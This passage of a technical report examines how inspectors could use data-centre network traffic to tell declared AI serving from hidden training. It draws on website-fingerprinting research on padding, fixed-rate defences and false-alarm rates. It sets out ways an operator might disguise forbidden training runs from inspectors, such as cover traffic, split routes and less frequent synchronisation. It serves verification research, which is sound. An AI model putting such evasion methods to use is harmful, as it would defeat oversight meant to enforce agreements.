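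*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports how fast a server with eight H200 chips produces cache while reading prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate was about 60 gigabits a second for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.6 for Ring-2.5-1T, in which only one layer in eight has a cache that grows with the length of the prompt.

At the MiniMax rate, the six prompt-reading servers in a reference pod would send 360 gigabits (45 gigabytes) of cache a second. MiniMax-M2.5 has 229 billion parameters, so its gradients take up 458 gigabytes. A pod training it with ten-second steps would have to send about 46 gigabytes a second, or twice that by the ring method. Average volume is therefore a weak way to tell cache transfers from gradients.

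Direction is more useful because the cache mostly flows one way, from the machines that read the prompt to those that write the reply, while gradient synchronisation sends similar amounts both ways. In serving, which machines exchange data with each other may also change. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek and Moonshot's Mooncake system send the full cache at every turn of a conversation to a writing unit chosen according to current load. In production data from Alibaba, the least busy writing unit in a group changed from one five-minute window to the next 42% of the time. But other services keep a conversation on one unit, so stable pairings don't prove that a site is training.

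Some of this traffic may eventually leave the building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes reading long prompts in one data centre and writing the answers in another, and estimates that a site with 10,000 chips would send out about 1.8 terabits a second, even with a model that produces little cache. The whole reference site, with ten times as many chips, sends 0.308 terabits a second when it serves at full rate. If operators adopt this design, taps at the building's edge will also record legitimate serving traffic far larger than the text of the answers.

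### Loading a model

A service has to load its model before it can answer anything, and again when it adds capacity, recovers from a failure or brings back a model it had removed to free up chips. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the stored size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as 805 gigabytes. Chips can read the model from storage or copy it from other chips that already hold it. The paper's software made several such copies at once within a rack in about 0.32 seconds.

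A model copy sent over a link between pods could be as large as a gradient exchange, but it runs in one direction and does not recur every few seconds. A training run as long as Beam's 21.9 days, with ten-second steps, would synchronise gradients about 189,000 times.

Low-communication training makes that difference much smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment with DiLoCo, one such method, in which copies of a 150-million-parameter model synchronised only once every 500 steps. At that interval, the 21.9-day run would synchronise 378 times, or once every 83 minutes. A busy service might load models that often, so the inspector would have to rely on the two-way flow or ask the operator to account for each large transfer.

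### Drawing the boundary around a serving unit

Serving can look light or heavy, depending on which machines the inspector counts as one unit. The table compares average rates for the examples above. It shows expert traffic at its calculated maximum, and its cache figures assume that the reference pod's H100s process prompts as fast as H200s.

| Traffic | Where it runs | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
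| Expert exchange, DeepSeek-V3, four servers reading prompts | Within a serving unit | Up to 1,040 |
| Cached context, MiniMax-M2.5, six servers reading prompts | Within a serving unit | 45 |
| Cached context, Ring-2.5-1T, six servers reading prompts | Within a serving unit | 1.9 |
| Answers from one reference pod, with wrapping | Out of a serving unit | 0.096 |
| Gradients, 671-billion-parameter model, ten-second steps | Between copies of the model | 134 each way |

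The contrast between gradients and tokens holds only if the inspector's boundary encloses every machine that works on a request, from the prompt to the last token of the answer. If the inspector draws the boundary around each server, exchanges between experts cross it, and genuine serving looks at least as heavy as training. If the boundary separates the machines that process prompts from those that generate answers, the key-value cache crosses it.

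Cankaya's suggestion of a boundary around each pod would be enough for DeepSeek's models. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), one prompt-reading group and one answer-writing group together use 176 chips. Both would fit in one of the reference site's 256-chip pods, with ten servers to spare. Only prompts, answers and occasional model loads would then have to cross the boundary. The operator would lose some efficiency, because a prompt-reading group could no longer send its cache to the least busy answer-writing group anywhere on the site.

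There would then be few honest explanations, apart from reinforcement learning, for heavy, repeated, two-way traffic between serving pods. Measurements that don't depend on the network, such as those in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), could provide a separate check. LLMPrism has no label for serving, so it could mistake some serving traffic for gradient synchronisation. The boundary would also make this matter less, because that traffic would stay inside the pods.

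## What padding has achieved against website fingerprinting

The operators in the previous examples had no reason to disguise their traffic. Most of the evidence on deliberate disguise comes from research on website fingerprinting, which is the recognition of web pages in encrypted traffic. Researchers have been designing attacks and defences since the late 1990s. Padding that adds little traffic has usually failed once attackers adapted to it. The defences that have resisted attacks best send data at fixed rates, which typically more than doubles the traffic and slows page loading.

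### The standard experiment

Much of the work concerns Tor, a network that hides its users by passing their encrypted traffic through three relays. The attacker watches the link between the user and the first relay, as an internet provider could. Tor sends all data in cells of 512 bytes, which hides the exact sizes of what it carries. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the clues that attackers still use: the timing, number, order and direction of packets, the bursts they come in, and totals such as volume and duration.

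To test a defence, researchers load each page on a list many times and record the packets. They train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on most of the recordings and test whether it can identify the page in each of the rest. Then they apply the defence to all the recordings, usually in simulation, and repeat the training and testing. They report the classifier's accuracy, the bandwidth overhead and any extra loading time.

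Retraining the attack matters because a real attacker can run the defence too. A defence called DFD lengthens each burst of packets by a random percentage, and its designers reported that no attack exceeded 15% accuracy. But they had trained the attacks on traffic in which the percentage never varied. Mathews, Holland and colleagues, in *SoK* (2023), trained a classifier on traffic with the random percentages and got about 94% accuracy, compared with 95% on undefended traffic.

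Most experiments use what researchers call a closed world, in which the user visits only pages on the list. In an open world the user may visit any page, so the attacker also has to recognise when a page is not on the list. The accuracy figures below are for closed worlds, which favour the attacker.

### Padding individual packets

The obvious defence is to hide the length of each packet. Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine defences of roughly this kind in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), using recordings of pages loaded through an encrypted proxy. In each trial they picked pages at random and used 20 recordings of each, 16 to train the attack and four to test it.

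Seven of the defences add padding to packets by a simple rule. The other two make one page's packet lengths resemble those of another, the target page. Direct target sampling draws each new length at random from those typical of the target page, then pads or splits the real packets to fit. Traffic morphing does the same but calculates in advance how to match the target page's lengths with the least extra data.

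Dyer and colleagues attacked all nine with a simple statistical classifier that used only the total loading time, the total bytes in each direction and the sizes of bursts, not the lengths of individual packets. A burst is everything sent one way before the direction changes. If a browser sends 100 bytes, receives packets of 1,500 and 100 bytes, then sends packets of 200 and 300 bytes, the bursts are 100, 1,600 and 500 bytes.

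The table gives the results for 128 pages, where a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. The last column is for a classifier that used only the total bytes in each direction.

| Defence | Rule | Bandwidth overhead | Accuracy from time, bytes and bursts | Accuracy from bytes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 93.9% | 80.1% |
| Session random | Add one random amount, under 256 bytes, to every packet in a session | 7.1% | 91.6% | 54.9% |
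| Packet random | Add a new random amount, under 256 bytes, to each packet | 7.1% | 93.5% | 77.4% |
| Linear | Round up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3.4% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Exponential | Round up to a power of two | 10.3% | 94.8% | 77.1% |
| Mice and elephants | Pad to 128 bytes or to the maximum | 39.3% | 91.7% | 72.3% |
| Full padding | Pad every packet to the maximum | 58.1% | 88.2% | 62.7% |
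| Random to maximum | Add a random amount, up to the maximum length | 28.8% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
| Direct target sampling | Draw lengths from another page | 66.5% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
| Traffic morphing | Same, at the lowest cost | 49.8% | 85.6% | 43.0% |

Full padding had looked much better in an earlier study, where it cut an attack's accuracy to about 7%. That attack depended on packet lengths, which full padding hides, but the number of packets still shows how large a page is. If padding adds 58% to pages of 200 and 900 kilobytes, they become 316 and 1,422 kilobytes and are as easy to tell apart as before. An attacker with only two pages to choose between could pick the right one 98% of the time from total bytes alone, despite traffic morphing.

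More padding didn't reliably give more protection. Full padding had eight times the overhead of adding one random amount per session, and the classifier's accuracy differed by about three percentage points. More elaborate classifiers were little better than the simple one, and Dyer and colleagues concluded that the choice of features mattered more than the learning method.

The experiment made the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. The browser kept no saved copies of pages, nobody loaded two pages at once, and the attacker knew the full list of candidates. These conditions inflate the attacker's accuracy, but they don't explain why padding changed it so little.

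### Sending at a fixed rate

Because time, volume and bursts revealed which page was being loaded, Dyer and colleagues also tested BuFLO, a defence designed to hide all three. It applies constant-rate shaping to a single page load, sending packets of one size at a fixed interval for at least a set time.

In the setting with the most overhead (419%), BuFLO sent 1,500 bytes every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds. Each page load therefore used at least 750 kilobytes in each direction, while the median page in the data set was 236 kilobytes in total. The best attack was 5.1% accurate. In the setting with the least overhead (94%), BuFLO used smaller packets, a longer interval and no minimum time, and the best attack was 27% accurate.

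BuFLO stops sending traffic once the page has loaded and a minimum time has passed, so if a page takes longer than the minimum, its loading time reveals its size. With the lowest-overhead setting, the accuracy of a classifier that used only total time rose from 10% to 27%, because a slow fixed rate increases the difference in loading time between small and large pages.

Those results came from simulations of an ideal sender. *CS-BuFLO* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) built a working version into SSH, a common program for encrypted connections. It adapts its rate to the speed of the page, but only occasionally and only in powers of two, so the changes reveal little. On the 200 most popular websites, the stronger of its two modes used 2.8 times the bandwidth of an undefended connection and took 3.3 times as long. It reduced the best attack's accuracy from 79% to 21%. The lighter mode used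 2.3 times the bandwidth and reduced the accuracy to 34%.

Tamaraw, which Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues proposed in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (2014), addresses BuFLO's stopping problem. It keeps the fixed rates but uses a slower one for uploads, which saves dummy data because browsers send much less than they receive. Each direction continues until its number of packets reaches a multiple of some number *L*. With *L* = 100, two pages that need 1,210 and 1,290 incoming packets both stop at 1,300. If their outgoing packets also end at the same multiple, the two pages produce identical traffic.

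### What a provable bound means

No classifier, present or future, can separate identical traffic. Tamaraw's designers could therefore calculate a limit on every attacker's accuracy instead of testing one attack after another. Suppose a defence sorts *n* equally likely pages into *k* groups, and all pages in a group look the same on the network. An attacker can at best recognise the group and guess one of its pages, so the average accuracy cannot exceed *k*/*n*.

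Cai and colleagues applied this to 800 websites. At an overhead of 130%, Tamaraw produced 18 groups, which limits an attacker's success rate to 18/800, or 2.25%. BuFLO produced 553 groups at the same overhead, for a limit of 69%. Stronger guarantees required much more overhead. Tamaraw limited attackers to 3.4% at an overhead of 199% in one configuration, and to 0.4% at 687% in another.

The limit is an average, so some pages get less protection than others. A very large page may be alone in its group, and then the attacker identifies it every time. The limit also depends on the list of pages and assumes the software sends exactly what the design prescribes. Earlier research cited in *CS-BuFLO* found that a busy processor slightly disturbs the intervals between packets, which can reveal information about the real data.

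Cai and colleagues also calculated the least overhead that any defence would need to keep an attacker's accuracy within a given limit. For example, if six pages are known in advance to be 100, 120, 150, 400, 420 and 450 kilobytes, a defence can pad the three small ones to 150 kilobytes and the three large ones to 450. This adds 160 kilobytes to the original 1,640, an overhead of 10%, and limits the attacker to identifying two pages in six, or 33%. Padding all six to 450 kilobytes would lower the limit to 17% but raise the overhead to 65%.

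By this measure, Tamaraw's 199% configuration had 31 times the minimum overhead, and its 687% configuration had about seven times the minimum. The minimum overhead for the 0.4% limit was therefore about 100%, so even the most efficient defence possible would have had to roughly double the traffic. The calculation is based only on the total size of each page. A defence that also has to hide timing, or that doesn't know the pages in advance, may need more.

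### Cheaper defences and how attackers beat them

Tor needs to stay fast, so its developers found fixed-rate sending unattractive. Most later designs try to disturb only the features that attackers rely on. They fall into a few kinds:

- **WTF-PAD** fills gaps. Page loads alternate between bursts and lulls, and the software inserts dummy packets into some of the lulls at random.
- **FRONT** adds random dummy packets, mostly near the start of a page load, where earlier classifiers had found many of their best clues. Their number and timing change with every visit.
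- **RegulaTor** makes bursts more regular. It sends each surge of downloaded data at a standard rate that starts high and then falls.
- **Surakav** uses a neural network to invent realistic traffic patterns and fits the real data into them.
- **Walkie-Talkie** pairs each page with another and pads their bursts until both produce the same sequence of incoming and outgoing packets.

Walkie-Talkie looked especially promising because it made the packet sequences of two pages identical, so an attacker should be right at most half the time. An attack that used only packet directions did reach nearly 50% accuracy, and the right page was among its top two guesses 98% of the time. But such a limit holds only for the features a defence makes identical, and Walkie-Talkie matched the order of packets but not their timing. When researchers gave a classifier the timing as well, its accuracy rose above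 90%.

The table compares these defences with Tamaraw. Its middle accuracy column comes from Mathews and colleagues, who tested FRONT and Interspace themselves and took the other figures from earlier studies. The last column shows the strongest published attacks listed in Khajavi and Wang's *Lightening the Load* (2026). The studies used different recordings, so small differences between columns mean little.

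| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Added loading time | Accuracy in Mathews and colleagues | Strongest attack in Khajavi and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| FRONT | 48% | 0% | 81.8% | 95.9% |
| Interspace | 98% | 0% | 76.1% | – |
| Surakav | – | – | – | 81.5% |
| RegulaTor | – | – | – | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

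Interspace is a set of padding rules that a program evolved by trial and error over several months and a researcher then adjusted by hand. Mathews and colleagues re-evaluated Interspace, FRONT and seven other recent defences. They recorded 19,000 page loads from 95 popular websites and another 19,000 from unrelated sites. They also gave the attacker advantages that the original studies had often left out, such as packet timing and several differently padded versions of each training recording.

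Most of the defences did much worse than their designers had reported. BiMorphing, which imitates the burst sizes of another website, was reported to cut the attacker's accuracy to 19%, but a deep-learning classifier reached 81%. In the open world, Mathews and colleagues measured precision, the share of the attacker's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of visits to listed sites that the attacker catches. Against FRONT, the attacker kept 71% recall at 97% precision. Against Interspace, which has twice FRONT's overhead, recall was 69% at the same precision, although its designers had reported at most 35%.

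The attacker would catch 710 of 1,000 visits to listed sites protected by FRONT and raise about 22 false alarms, assuming an equal number of visits to unlisted sites, as in the recordings. If only one visit in a hundred went to a listed site, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 218 false alarms for every 71 correct ones, and precision would fall to about 25%. An attacker looking for something rare therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than these tests require.

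TrafficSliver, a low-overhead defence, cut attackers' accuracy to 5.4% by splitting each page load across several routes through Tor, without adding dummy data. It works only if the attacker can see just one of the routes, because someone who watches all of them can reassemble the traffic.

### Making the bound cheaper

Tamaraw remains unbroken, and the most recent work tries to keep its guarantee with less overhead. Khajavi and Wang's Adaptive Tamaraw starts every page load at the same fixed rates. Beforehand, it sorts recorded page loads into typical patterns and puts similar patterns from different pages into groups of at least *k*. Once a classifier can place a new page load in a group, the defence switches to lower-overhead rates chosen for that group. Page loads in a group can switch only at one set time, so the timing doesn't distinguish the pages within the group.

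The largest combined reduction in bandwidth overhead and added loading time, 99 percentage points, came with groups of two patterns and *L* = 1,000. Average bandwidth overhead fell from 258% to 223%, and added loading time fell from 199% to 135%. Small groups give weak protection, however. With groups of two and *L* = 100, the calculated limit on an attacker's accuracy was about 75%. Groups of 30 with *L* = 1,000 lowered the limit to below 17%, but with 248% bandwidth overhead and 150% added loading time.

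Khajavi and Wang treat groups of seven with *L* = 100 as a practical compromise. This setting had a limit of about 45% and added 144% to bandwidth and 74% to loading time, compared with 158% and 83% for ordinary Tamaraw. They trained four leading attacks on four versions of the defended traffic with different sending rates. All the results stayed below the calculated limits, and the strongest attack came within two to five percentage points. The limit is therefore a realistic estimate of what a good attacker can achieve, and an attacker who falls far short of it may be using a poor classifier.

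The adaptive version greatly reduces bandwidth overhead only for pages in its training data. When added loading time had to stay below 10%, it cut the overhead by 52 percentage points for those pages but by only two for new ones.

### Ordinary web traffic in 2026

*Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (Cebere, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for ordinary encrypted browsing outside Tor, using HTTP/2, the protocol that carries about 60% of browser traffic. The attacker already knows which website the user is visiting and tries to identify the page. The researchers took 100 pages from each of five sites, replayed them 500 times under each defence and tuned five classifiers separately for every combination of site and defence.

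The attacks' F1 scores combine precision and recall, and run from about 0.01 for guessing among 100 pages to 1 for a perfect attack. Without a defence, several classifiers scored at least 0.9 on every site. The table shows the best attack on each of four defences that run in the user's browser. HTTPOS splits requests into pieces, and LLaMA reorders and delays requests and adds dummy ones. The Tamaraw version tested is an approximation, because an HTTP/2 application can't fully control when the operating system sends each packet.

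| Defence | Amazon | BBC | Reddit | Udemy | Wikipedia | Median extra download | Median extra loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPOS | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 210% | 40% |
| FRONT | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 580% | 50% |
| Tamaraw, approximated | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 370% | 100% |

Even with these large overheads, protection varied so much between websites that a test on only one would have been misleading. The approximation of Tamaraw worked well on Amazon and the BBC but hardly at all on Udemy, where the right page was among the attacker's top five guesses 99% of the time.

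FRONT added far more overhead in ordinary browsing than on Tor. Tor carries everything in one stream, so dummy packets anywhere in it help to hide the rest. An ordinary browser opens separate connections to several servers, and each connection needs its own padding. Defences that run on the servers had the same problem. On the BBC's pages, protecting any single server left the attacker with at most about two plausible pages, while protecting all of them with a server version of Tamaraw left about 63.

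The amount of training data also made a large difference. In preliminary tests with 100 recordings per page, the best attack on Wikipedia pages protected by FRONT scored 0.065. With 500 recordings per page and individually tuned classifiers, the best attack scored 0.43 against the same settings. On the BBC's pages, the best attack's score against FRONT rose from 0.59 to 0.89. A defence that looks strong against an attacker with little training data may fail against one who collects more.

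Cebere and colleagues also designed defences around features of HTTP/2, such as sending several requests at once over one connection. In the browser, these cut the added delay by 55 to 98% and the extra downloads by 20 to 66%. They left the attacker with an estimated seven or more plausible pages on every site, including Udemy, where the approximation of Tamaraw had left about 2.5. Protection was more even across sites, but narrowing 100 pages to seven is still a considerable loss of privacy.

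### How cheap a defence could be

Some of the overhead of existing defences comes from poor design. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, calculated the least information that traffic can reveal for a given amount of disturbance. They measured disturbance by how far a defence shifts the statistical distribution of a traffic feature, such as the gaps between packets, which isn't a direct measure of bandwidth overhead. They proved that each equal increase in disturbance removes less information than the one before. To hide the difference between two equally likely pages completely, a defence must shift both distributions to a common midpoint, which typically takes a disturbance of half the distance between them.

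They compared three defences with this minimum, using only packet timing and the five pairs of websites whose timing differed most. Revealing one bit would identify the page completely. FRONT used 89% of the budget that would have hidden the timing difference, and revealed 0.028 bits more than the minimum. WTF-PAD used 84% and revealed 0.034 bits more than the minimum. Both disturbed the traffic almost enough to hide the difference, but partly in the wrong places, because their rules don't depend on how the two pages differ. TrafficSliver used 46% of the budget and revealed 0.124 bits more than the minimum.

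Each of these small numbers describes a single gap between packets. A page load contains hundreds of gaps, and an attacker can combine the information from them, which may be why classifiers still identify most pages behind FRONT and WTF-PAD. The analysis covers defences that treat each packet independently, and it does not establish whether defences that adapt as traffic arrives have stricter limits.

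Better design can't remove the overhead altogether. In *Anonymity Trilemma* (2018), Das, Meiser and colleagues studied a harder problem, keeping someone who watches an entire network from learning who sent or received a message. They proved that a system can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and little cover traffic. Strong anonymity here means that the observer can do only negligibly better than guessing.

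A message can only be hidden among other messages. If a relay forwards each one immediately and few people are sending, the observer can match what comes in with what goes out. To prevent this, the relay can hold messages until more real ones arrive, which adds delay, or other users can send dummy messages all the time, which uses bandwidth. Tor adds little delay or dummy traffic, so it can't offer strong anonymity against this kind of observer.

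Tamaraw shows a similar trade-off on a single connection. In Khajavi and Wang's tests, keeping the added loading time below 10% required a bandwidth overhead of at least 279%. Allowing up to 45% more loading time reduced the overhead to 124%, and allowing up to 250% more reduced it to 66%.

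## Which of those findings hold in a data centre inspection

Research on website fingerprinting suggests that low-overhead disguises fail once the observer adapts, and that reliable ones need more dummy data than real data. Neither result applies directly to a data centre. An inspector has more time, more access and a simpler question to answer than someone spying on a Tor user, but the operator controls far more than a browser does.

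| | Website fingerprinting | Data centre inspection | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | A stranger on the user's connection | An inspector with rights under an agreement | Inspector |
| Time | Seconds per page load | Weeks or months per training run | Inspector |
| Access | Passive recording, usually at one point | Taps at several points, questions, tests and visits | Inspector |
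| Question | Usually which of about 100 pages | Whether a site that declares serving is also training | Inspector |
| What the hiding party can change | Packets on the way to and from the browser | Machines, software, supposed users and the training method | Operator |
| Labelled examples | As many as the attacker cares to record | Very few of real cheating | Operator |
| Cost of an error | A wrong guess about one page | A false accusation or a missed training run | Operator |

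### Padding cannot take traffic away

Padding makes two activities look alike by adding traffic to the one with less until it matches the other. It cannot reduce the traffic of the busier one, because it cannot leave out data that the receiver needs.

Padding helps the operator hide training at the outer wall of a data centre. Serving sends more data in and out than training does, so invented requests and answers can bring a training site's traffic up to the level of a serving site's. Hiding training is harder between pods, because pods that train together exchange gradients, while pods that serve separate users exchange almost nothing. To make the two look the same on those links, the operator would have to send dummy traffic between serving pods all year, so that traffic didn't change when a forbidden training run started.

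For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, each pod sends about 400 gigabytes per training step. With ten-second steps, that is 320 gigabits a second, compared with 0.77 gigabits a second of answers from a serving pod. Padding the serving pod's traffic to match would add an overhead of more than 40,000%, far above that of any website defence. Each pod's outward links could easily carry this, since they have room for 102,400 gigabits a second in each direction. The operator's main difficulty would be explaining the traffic, because an inspector, unlike someone eavesdropping on a Tor user, can ask why pods with separate users send each other so much data.

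The direction of traffic is also hard to disguise. According to the survey by Cui and colleagues, defences can change the number, timing and bursts of packets, but not the direction in which a real packet travels. An operator could add a false return flow to a one-way cache transfer, but could not remove one direction of a gradient exchange.

All this applies only to the data that a given computation needs. An operator can reduce the real traffic by redesigning the training to synchronise less often. The argument also assumes that the inspector watches every route between pods. Splitting traffic over several routes, as TrafficSliver does on Tor, would work against an inspector who left some fibres untapped.

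### Months of observation and the right to ask

A fingerprinting attacker has to judge each page load from very little data. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) cut every recording at 5,000 cells (about 2.6 megabytes) and at 47 seconds or less. A training run repeats its gradient exchange many times, so an inspector who missed 99% of the 189,000 exchanges in a run like Beam's would still see almost 1,900.

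The usual attacker can also only listen. *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) describes an eavesdropper who cannot add, drop or change packets. An inspector, however, can run tests. For example, the operator could agree to disconnect the links between a few randomly chosen pods that are supposed to be serving for an hour. Independent copies of a served model would keep answering users, while a training run spread over those pods would stall.

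Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the inspector temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the site itself. They also argue that physical inspections can often stand in for technical tools that nobody has built yet.

The inspector can also keep records of packet sizes and times and re-examine them when better classifiers appear. Many website defences looked strong until someone published a new attack, so an operator would have to worry about future methods as well as current ones.

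### What the operator controls

A data centre operator controls the application as well as the packets, and can invent users, reschedule jobs or change how the training works, whereas a Tor user's padding software cannot change the web page, which belongs to someone else. The operator may also know exactly how the inspector's detector works. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that the operator knows the method, the settings and the alarm threshold, and everything else except the random noise in the inspector's meter. This is sensible if the operator is a state, which could build a copy of the detector and test disguises against it in private.

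Anyone can train a website classifier by loading a web page a thousand times. An inspector's classifier is harder to train because there is no collection of real attempts to cheat on an AI agreement, so researchers have to invent examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used 93 training workloads, 59 of which imitated inference or work unrelated to machine learning. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 680 recordings of four kinds of disguised training. These tests are useful, but a well-funded operator would look for a disguise they don't include. Kimpson and colleagues cite a telemetry classifier that identified training with 98.2% accuracy in ordinary tests and 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

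One way around the shortage is to learn what honest work looks like and flag anything that differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares a detector built without examples of training or evasion with a classifier fitted to labelled examples of training. The detector's drawback is that honest work changes too. A new model can need a seventh of the cache traffic of an older one, and new software can halve the traffic between experts. The operator chooses when to make these changes, so it could start a forbidden run on the day of a genuine upgrade.

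### How laboratory results fared outside the laboratory

Juarez and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker's training data no longer match the user's situation. Their main classifier identified 100 home pages with about 77% accuracy when conditions matched. When the user had a second page loading in the background, accuracy fell below 10%, even though they counted either page as a correct answer. Training the classifier in Leuven and testing it in New York cut accuracy from 67% to 9%. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 69% between two data centres in Singapore and New York, probably because their connections were similar. Changes to the pages alone brought accuracy below 50% in less than ten days.

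Some of these problems are smaller in an inspection. The inspector can calibrate a detector on the site's own network, and separate links for each pod would keep traffic from unrelated jobs from mixing. It is harder to keep the detector from going out of date. Juarez and colleagues point out that an attacker has to record new traffic and retrain every time the pages change, and an inspector would have to do the same for every new model or serving system.

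*Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) used genuine Tor traffic collected at an exit relay, the last of the three relays, which can see the website but not the user. Accuracy was above 95% when the attacker monitored five popular websites, below 80% for 25 and about 60% for 100. The source of the training data mattered even more. On the most favourable of ten sets of five sites, the attack's average precision was 0.52 (out of 1) when trained on genuine traffic and 0.03 when trained on an automated browser's traffic.

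Laboratory examples of disguised training are like the traffic from that automated browser, and an inspector has no equivalent of an exit relay for collecting real examples. Average accuracy can also mislead. In a test on less popular sites, the attack's accuracy was again around 60%, but for 262 of the 307 sites it missed more than three quarters of visits. One heavily used, easily recognised site had raised the average. Similarly, a detector that nearly always identifies ordinary serving correctly could have a high overall score and still miss most forbidden runs.

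Shadbeh and colleagues think Cherubin's team made the attack too weak. The attack's training data was labelled only with the website, not the page, and was collected at a different relay from the one where a real attacker would listen. Shadbeh's team ran its own entry relay for more than a year and combined unlabelled traffic from real users with recordings of its own visits. Its best attack, trained on visits made from Australia, caught 92% of visits made from Canada. About 96% of the attack's alarms were correct when there were ten other page loads for each monitored one.

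That attack used only the direction of packets. Two newer attacks that rely more on timing did slightly better on a standard laboratory data set but failed almost completely on the second network. They recovered when the training data included data from both. An inspector should therefore trust the amount and direction of traffic more than its exact timing, especially when using a detector from another site.

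Work on AI traffic has not yet addressed this criticism. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studies encrypted connections to AI services and still gives the attacker labelled recordings of every category that can occur.

### A yes-or-no question

In most fingerprinting studies, the attacker must name the right page out of about 100, whereas an inspector only needs to know whether training is going on. Wang argued in *The One-Page Setting* (2021) that researchers had overrated the defences by making the attacker's task too hard. In Wang's version, the attacker chooses one page and decides whether each visit was to that page.

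The table shows the results for one attack. "Caught" is the share of visits to monitored pages that the attack recognised, and "false" is the share of other visits that it wrongly flagged. In the last column the attacker monitors 50 pages but does not have to say which one the user visited. Decoy is a defence that loads a second page alongside every real one.

| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Name the right page | One page, yes or no | Fifty pages, yes or no |
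|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% caught, 3% false | 99% caught, 1% false | 98% caught, 2% false |
| WTF-PAD | 32% | 60% caught, 15% false | 98% caught, 4% false | 94% caught, 8% false |
| FRONT | 67% | 19% caught, 8% false | 93% caught, 13% false | 80% caught, 17% false |
| Decoy | 98% | 31% caught, 9% false | 91% caught, 10% false | 86% caught, 13% false |
| Tamaraw | 107% | 3% caught, 4% false | 91% caught, 21% false | 51% caught, 31% false |

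Tamaraw's provable limit still holds, but it limits how often an attacker can pick the right page from a long list, not how well an attacker can tell whether a visit was to one chosen page. Repeated visits to one page are similar in size, so Tamaraw pads them to a few of its fixed lengths, while visits to other pages spread over many more. An attacker who says yes only at the lengths where the chosen page dominates catches 92.5% of its visits and wrongly flags 17.6% of the others.

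Decoy loads a second page alongside the one the user visits, but a sensitive page in the traffic is still strong evidence of a real visit, because such pages are seldom used as decoys. Cover traffic that an operator runs alongside training has the same weakness, because it adds a second pattern without removing the training pattern.

The last column is the better guide to an inspection, because "training" covers many models, chips and ways of dividing the work. Tamaraw regained much of its effectiveness as the monitored pages became more varied. An inspector benefits fully from asking a yes-or-no question only if all the forbidden runs share some feature, such as a large two-way exchange between pods.

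### Eighty-eight false alarms a year

If a detector checked the reference site's traffic in hourly windows and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, an honest site would set off about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year. A hundred such sites would set off 24 a day. If the detector judged each of the 400 pods separately, the reference site alone would produce about 35,000 a year. Even with only 88 alarms a year, if each one led to an inspection, a single site would take about a month to use up the seven yearly inspections that the United States wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

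Most alarms would be false even if someone were cheating. Suppose one of 100 sites secretly trains for 526 hours, the length of the Beam run, and the detector flags 90% of those hours. That gives 473 correct alarms and about 8,750 false ones, so only one alarm in 20 is correct. Juarez and colleagues found the same problem with web traffic. Their classifier caught 80% of visits to four monitored home pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other visits. If users visited 30,000 pages equally often, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. In real browsing logs, where the four pages made up 3.5% of visits, 53% of its alarms would be correct.

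Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is low also takes a lot of honest traffic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* sets one of its detection rules to add no false alarms on 420 recordings of inference and work unrelated to AI. By a standard rule of thumb, no errors in *n* independent tests means that the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For 420 tests that is 0.7%, which would allow 63 false alarms a year on hourly windows. Even this is optimistic, because the researchers tuned the rule on those same recordings, and the recordings were not independent but repeated runs of 17 models and 25 other programs. An inspector would need about 26,000 hours of honest traffic without a false alarm, or three years at one site, to show that a detector gives less than one false alarm a year.

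### When averaging helps

The 473 correct alarms in the example would all come from one site within three weeks, while an honest site would produce about five alarms in that time. The inspector could therefore ignore single alarms and act only when there are alarms in at least four of a day's 24 hourly windows. If each window at an honest site has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the site would reach that threshold on about one day in 11,000, or once in 30 years. A training run that causes alarms in half of its windows would almost certainly reach it on the first full day.

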